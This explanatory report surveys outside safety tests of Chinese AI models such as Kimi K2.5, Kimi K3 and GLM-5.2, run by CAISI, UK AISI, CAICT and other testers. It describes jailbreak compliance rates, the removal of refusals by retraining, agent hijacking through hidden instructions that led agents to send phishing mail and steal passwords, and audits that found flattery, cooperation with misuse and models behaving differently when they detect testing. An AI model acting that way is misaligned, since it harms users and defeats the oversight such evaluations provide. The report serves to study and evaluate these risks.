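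Cultural bias in safety benchmarks is unlikely to be the main reason for Z.ai's and Alibaba's low totals. Culture does affect what people regard as harmful content, and so what a benchmark should treat as unsafe, but both companies got their best summer grades in the domain that uses such benchmarks.

The reply is weakest on dangerous capabilities, because working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in any culture. Chinese officials have said much the same in their own documents. A draft standard from Shanghai, which the Future of Life Institute summarizes for its reviewers, lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the high-risk abilities of large models, though its detailed testing requirements concentrate on cyber attacks.

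Concern about losing control of AI also exists in China. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, sits on the index's review panel. Colville reports that in September 2026 Zeng wrote in a newspaper for Communist Party officials that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until its controllability is guaranteed. For a source closer to the Chinese field, readers can turn to Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July and also tests models itself.

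The Transparency Index is less open to the charge of cultural bias, because most of its indicators cover plain facts, such as whether Alibaba published risk results when it launched Qwen3. It also gave Mistral, a European company, a lower score than either Chinese company.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around China's main AI conference, says that several people in the Chinese field offered a more practical defense. They blamed American limits on computing power for leaving developers with less of it for testing. This is plausible for dangerous-capability tests of agents, which can take thousands of long runs. But it doesn't explain why companies keep existing results private, since publishing the content-safety scores they prepare for regulators would take no more computing power.

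## What outside testers found when developers published little

Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public, even if its developer has published nothing about safety. Since 2025, university researchers, government institutes and research groups have tested several leading Chinese models this way. Their results show users how a model behaves but don't count as disclosure by the developer, so a table that tracks a company across releases should list them in a separate column.

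### How often Kimi K2.5 refused

Researchers from ten institutions, including Oxford, Brown and Imperial College London, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and published the results in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. Clark (2026) summarized them in *Import AI 454* in April and called K2.5 probably the best large open-weight model available.

The researchers compared it with DeepSeek V3.2 and two American models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested its knowledge of dangerous weapons and its hacking skills, ran an automated audit of its behavior, and asked it about politically sensitive subjects.

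K2.5 was about as capable as the American models in subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused far fewer requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The findings matter most together, because a model is most useful to an attacker when it is both capable and unlikely to refuse.

K2.5 nevertheless started with a perfect refusal rate on HarmBench, one of the public benchmarks DeepSeek used for R1. A customer who saw only that score could easily conclude that K2.5's safeguards were as good as any American model's. HarmBench has been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models to refuse similar requests.

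The researchers also retrained a copy of K2.5 to comply with harmful requests. One expert quickly and cheaply removed nearly all of its HarmBench refusals, and the copy kept nearly all of its abilities. DeepSeek didn't publish such an experiment for R1. The K2.5 result helps businesses better estimate how quickly a skilled person could remove a model's refusals.

K2.5 was much better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.2 but worse than the American models. The gap was widest in the behavioral audit, where K2.5 scored substantially higher than both American models on misaligned behavior, flattering its users, following harmful instructions from whoever deploys it, and cooperating with misuse. Audits of this kind usually rely on another AI model to judge the conversations, so this one would be worth repeating with a different judge.

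Clark sees a "very real east-west divide" in the audit scores, but two Chinese and two American models are a small sample for that conclusion. He also notes that K2.5's problems were less severe than V3.2's, and takes this as evidence that more capable models tend to be safer, at least superficially. That may be true of the two Chinese models, but it can't explain why K2.5 refused less than GPT-5.2, which had similar abilities in the dangerous subjects. The developers' training choices probably account for much of that difference.

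On sensitive Chinese political topics, K2.5 refused more often than the American models but less often than V3.2. Clark objects that he saw no matching test on sensitive Western topics. Without one, it is hard to tell censorship from a model's familiarity with one culture.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Moonshot, and some of the researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship program. These ties could have biased the findings, although Clark's main conclusion is that Moonshot had built a very good model. K2.5's weights are public, so researchers with no link to a competitor can repeat the work.

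### Kimi K3, tested before the weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

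An outside test published this early is unusually valuable because the developer can still delay releasing the weights if the results are alarming. The two institutes found that K3 was the strongest open-weight model they had tested on these tasks, but well behind the best American models.

The institutes used ExploitBench to test how well models could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The scores include credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash or reading its memory. K3 didn't achieve the most serious step, running the attacker's own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average.

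In the other test, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. But an attacker could try repeatedly, and if K3's true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. This estimate is very rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

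UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They said a real attack would be harder than the test, in which nobody defended the simulated network, K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that the attack could be completed.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full abilities, so the scores don't show how the safeguards compare. The public versions have filters that could block the work, so the scores may also exaggerate the advantage an ordinary attacker would gain from an American model, and some attackers may find a weaker model more useful if it doesn't block their requests.

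The institutes also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted before its weights were released, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once it could download the weights. Testers in this position have to choose between an early result, which might still influence the release, and a thorough one.

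### Where GLM-5.2's safeguards worked

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it had published no results on cyber ability, agent security or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for help with cyber attacks, each with an obviously harmful purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which required working step by step toward a functioning attack, and it never refused.

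CAISI's explanation is that the safeguards react to openly malicious wording but don't fully prevent help with the same kind of work when the request is worded neutrally. A test made up of single questions, like the one in China's national standard, could completely miss this behavior. Whether the behavior is a fault depends partly on who is asking, since defenders such as Hugging Face's security team have relied on the same help.

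GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the information was correct. The results therefore don't show how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

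The most favorable results concern agent hijacking through hidden instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

Z.ai could have used such a result in its advertising, so a missing result isn't necessarily a bad one.

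CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any filters, as a business that downloads the model might do. For the security and safeguard tests, it used the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. This is a fair comparison of what users receive, but Z.ai's platform has extra safeguards and might have done better. CAISI also didn't test a copy of GLM-5.2 altered to remove its refusals, so it describes its results as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse.

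CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also includes security and safeguard test results for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which it used as comparison models. Someone looking for outside evidence on either model therefore needs to read the GLM-5.2 assessment.

Small differences between scores mean little here too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of K3 about two weeks later. The set-up may explain the difference, since CAISI had written its own version of the benchmark for the GLM-5.2 assessment. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than this discrepancy, but a two-point lead wouldn't be.

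### A government tester with a stake

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its tasks include comparing American and "adversary" AI and assessing international competition. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

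The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents that ran on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

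The main finding is credible, even though these numbers suited the secretary's argument, because DeepSeek itself had reported a rate of 85.9% for R1 less than two weeks earlier. The two tests differ more on the size of the gap. CAISI found a nearly twelvefold difference, which is well above any in DeepSeek's figures.

CAISI's evaluation also covered R1-0528 and V3.1, which DeepSeek's report had left out. CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three models it evaluated, even though V3.1 was newer.

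CAISI's next two reports contain much less about safety. The first covers Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI found that the model solved 40% of the problems in a hacking benchmark called Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test when it responded in Chinese, and 7% in English. The report has no results on jailbreaks or harmful requests.

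The other is an evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro by CAISI (2026), which covers only capability and cost. CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some are private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. If a developer's choice of benchmarks can change its capability results that much, it could do the same to its safety results.

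CAISI's choices deserve the same scrutiny. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the center probably has a political agenda. It notes that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one.

CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro includes one figure that matters for safety, an estimate that the model could solve 32% of a difficult set of hacking problems, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. In June, reviewers for the AI Safety Index found no cyber results for V4 from DeepSeek itself. CAISI based its estimate on only part of the test, but for someone worried about V4-Pro's hacking ability, it is much more useful than having no figure.

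CAISI's position probably affects which questions it asks and how officials present the answers more than it affects the scores. It has published findings that favor Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4-Pro's lower cost on five of seven benchmarks. Others can check its results on public benchmarks but can't repeat its safeguard and hijacking tests, which CAISI keeps private. Readers have to trust CAISI on those tests, much as they have to trust DeepSeek on its unpublished jailbreak questions.

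### CAICT's results without names

China's most regular tester is CAICT, the state think tank. Its July 2025 assessments rated nine of 15 models medium-risk and two high-risk.

ChinAI (2026) appears to describe these as tests of models that write software. This matters because a model could pose a high risk as a programming assistant but an ordinary one as a general chatbot.

CAICT left the names out of most of the results, but its totals show that only six models fell outside the medium-risk category. At least three of Alibaba's nine models must therefore have been in it. The totals don't show which ones, or whether any Alibaba model was at high risk.

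CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, tested the full-size R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, according to a report CAICT published in November 2025. The report also covers work at Peking University, where researchers found that certain inputs could make R1 reason without stopping, which could waste a great deal of an operator's computing power.

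CAICT also wrote in the report that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to provoke it. It did not name the model or give the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether the rate tripled from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT has long kept its test results anonymous. According to ChinAI, it tested seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text against various attacks in the last quarter of 2024, without publicly attributing scores to companies. CAICT works with a Chinese industry alliance to get developers to take part, and they may agree only if their scores stay anonymous. Anonymous testing can still improve safety if developers fix the problems CAICT finds, but it doesn't help customers choose a model.

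The alternatives in China have not been kept up to date. When ChinAI checked in mid-2025, SuperCLUE-Safety, an early Chinese safety benchmark, had not added new models since January 2024. Flames, a test of models' values from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, still showed results from December 2023. Customers could not use either to assess R1 or any later model.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize the results. The program covers the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests for agents. Named certificates would be an improvement, but a company that expects a poor result can decline to register, and a certificate without a score would have the same weakness as a pass under the national standard.

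### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

The safety research group Concordia AI tests models from named companies. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform follows models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

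Concordia AI's testing covers four kinds of risk, which are cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. These include all three subjects in SemiAnalysis's claim about missing dangerous-capability tests. The testing can't replace a developer's own report of its tests, but it can give readers an outside view of the same risks.

Concordia AI argues that the platform is needed because developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and lack independent verification, while one-off outside tests can't show whether risks are rising or falling. The K2.5 study illustrates the limits of one-off tests. It examined one model in detail in early 2026, but Moonshot released two more generations of its flagship before the end of October.

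A platform like this can also avoid most of the difficulty of comparing Moonshot's cyber score with Z.ai's, because it tests many companies' models with the same method. But any flaw in the method affects every company's results. For example, a biology test that consists mainly of textbook questions will overstate the danger from all models trained on the textbooks.

Loss of control is probably the hardest of the four risks to test from outside. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework mentions models that recognize when they are being tested. Such a model can behave well on a monitoring platform and then behave differently in a customer's office. Developers' own tests have the same problem, but developers can compare the results with records of how the model behaves in daily use, which outsiders rarely have.

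### Which models outsiders can test

The table shows when the tests of individual models came out. For GLM-5.2, it gives the date on the report's cover, but the report includes the company's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised the report after the cover date.

| Model | Tester | First available | Results published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Ability, jailbreaks, hijacking, censorship |
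| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Ability, censorship |
| Kimi K2.5 | Researchers from ten institutions | Early 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | Weapons, cyber attacks, behavior, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Mid-June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Ability, jailbreaks, hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber attacks |

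All six outside tests were published after launch, four of them less than six weeks after. DeepSeek took almost eight months to publish its own results for R1, so outside testers can sometimes inform users sooner than the developer does.

SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases, but the tests cover only six models, from three companies. None of the assessments in the table focuses on a model from ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax or StepFun. UK AISI says it chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model at cyber attacks. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves out models small enough to run on a laptop, and those may be easier to jailbreak.

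Open weights make outside testing much easier. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers and test it without going through Z.ai. Only the developer of a closed model can give testers a version with the filters switched off, so testers would need Alibaba's help to measure what Qwen4-Max can do without its outer safeguards. If more Chinese companies keep their flagship models closed or delay releasing the weights, they will retain more control over misuse, but outsiders will find it harder to check their claims.

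Even with the weights, outside testers can examine only the finished model. UK AISI and CAISI could measure K3's hacking ability, but they couldn't have learned from the finished model that earlier versions had crashed Moonshot's systems. Only Moonshot has the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the training restrictions, so although anyone can now test the public version on hacking problems, nobody outside the company can measure how much difference those restrictions made.
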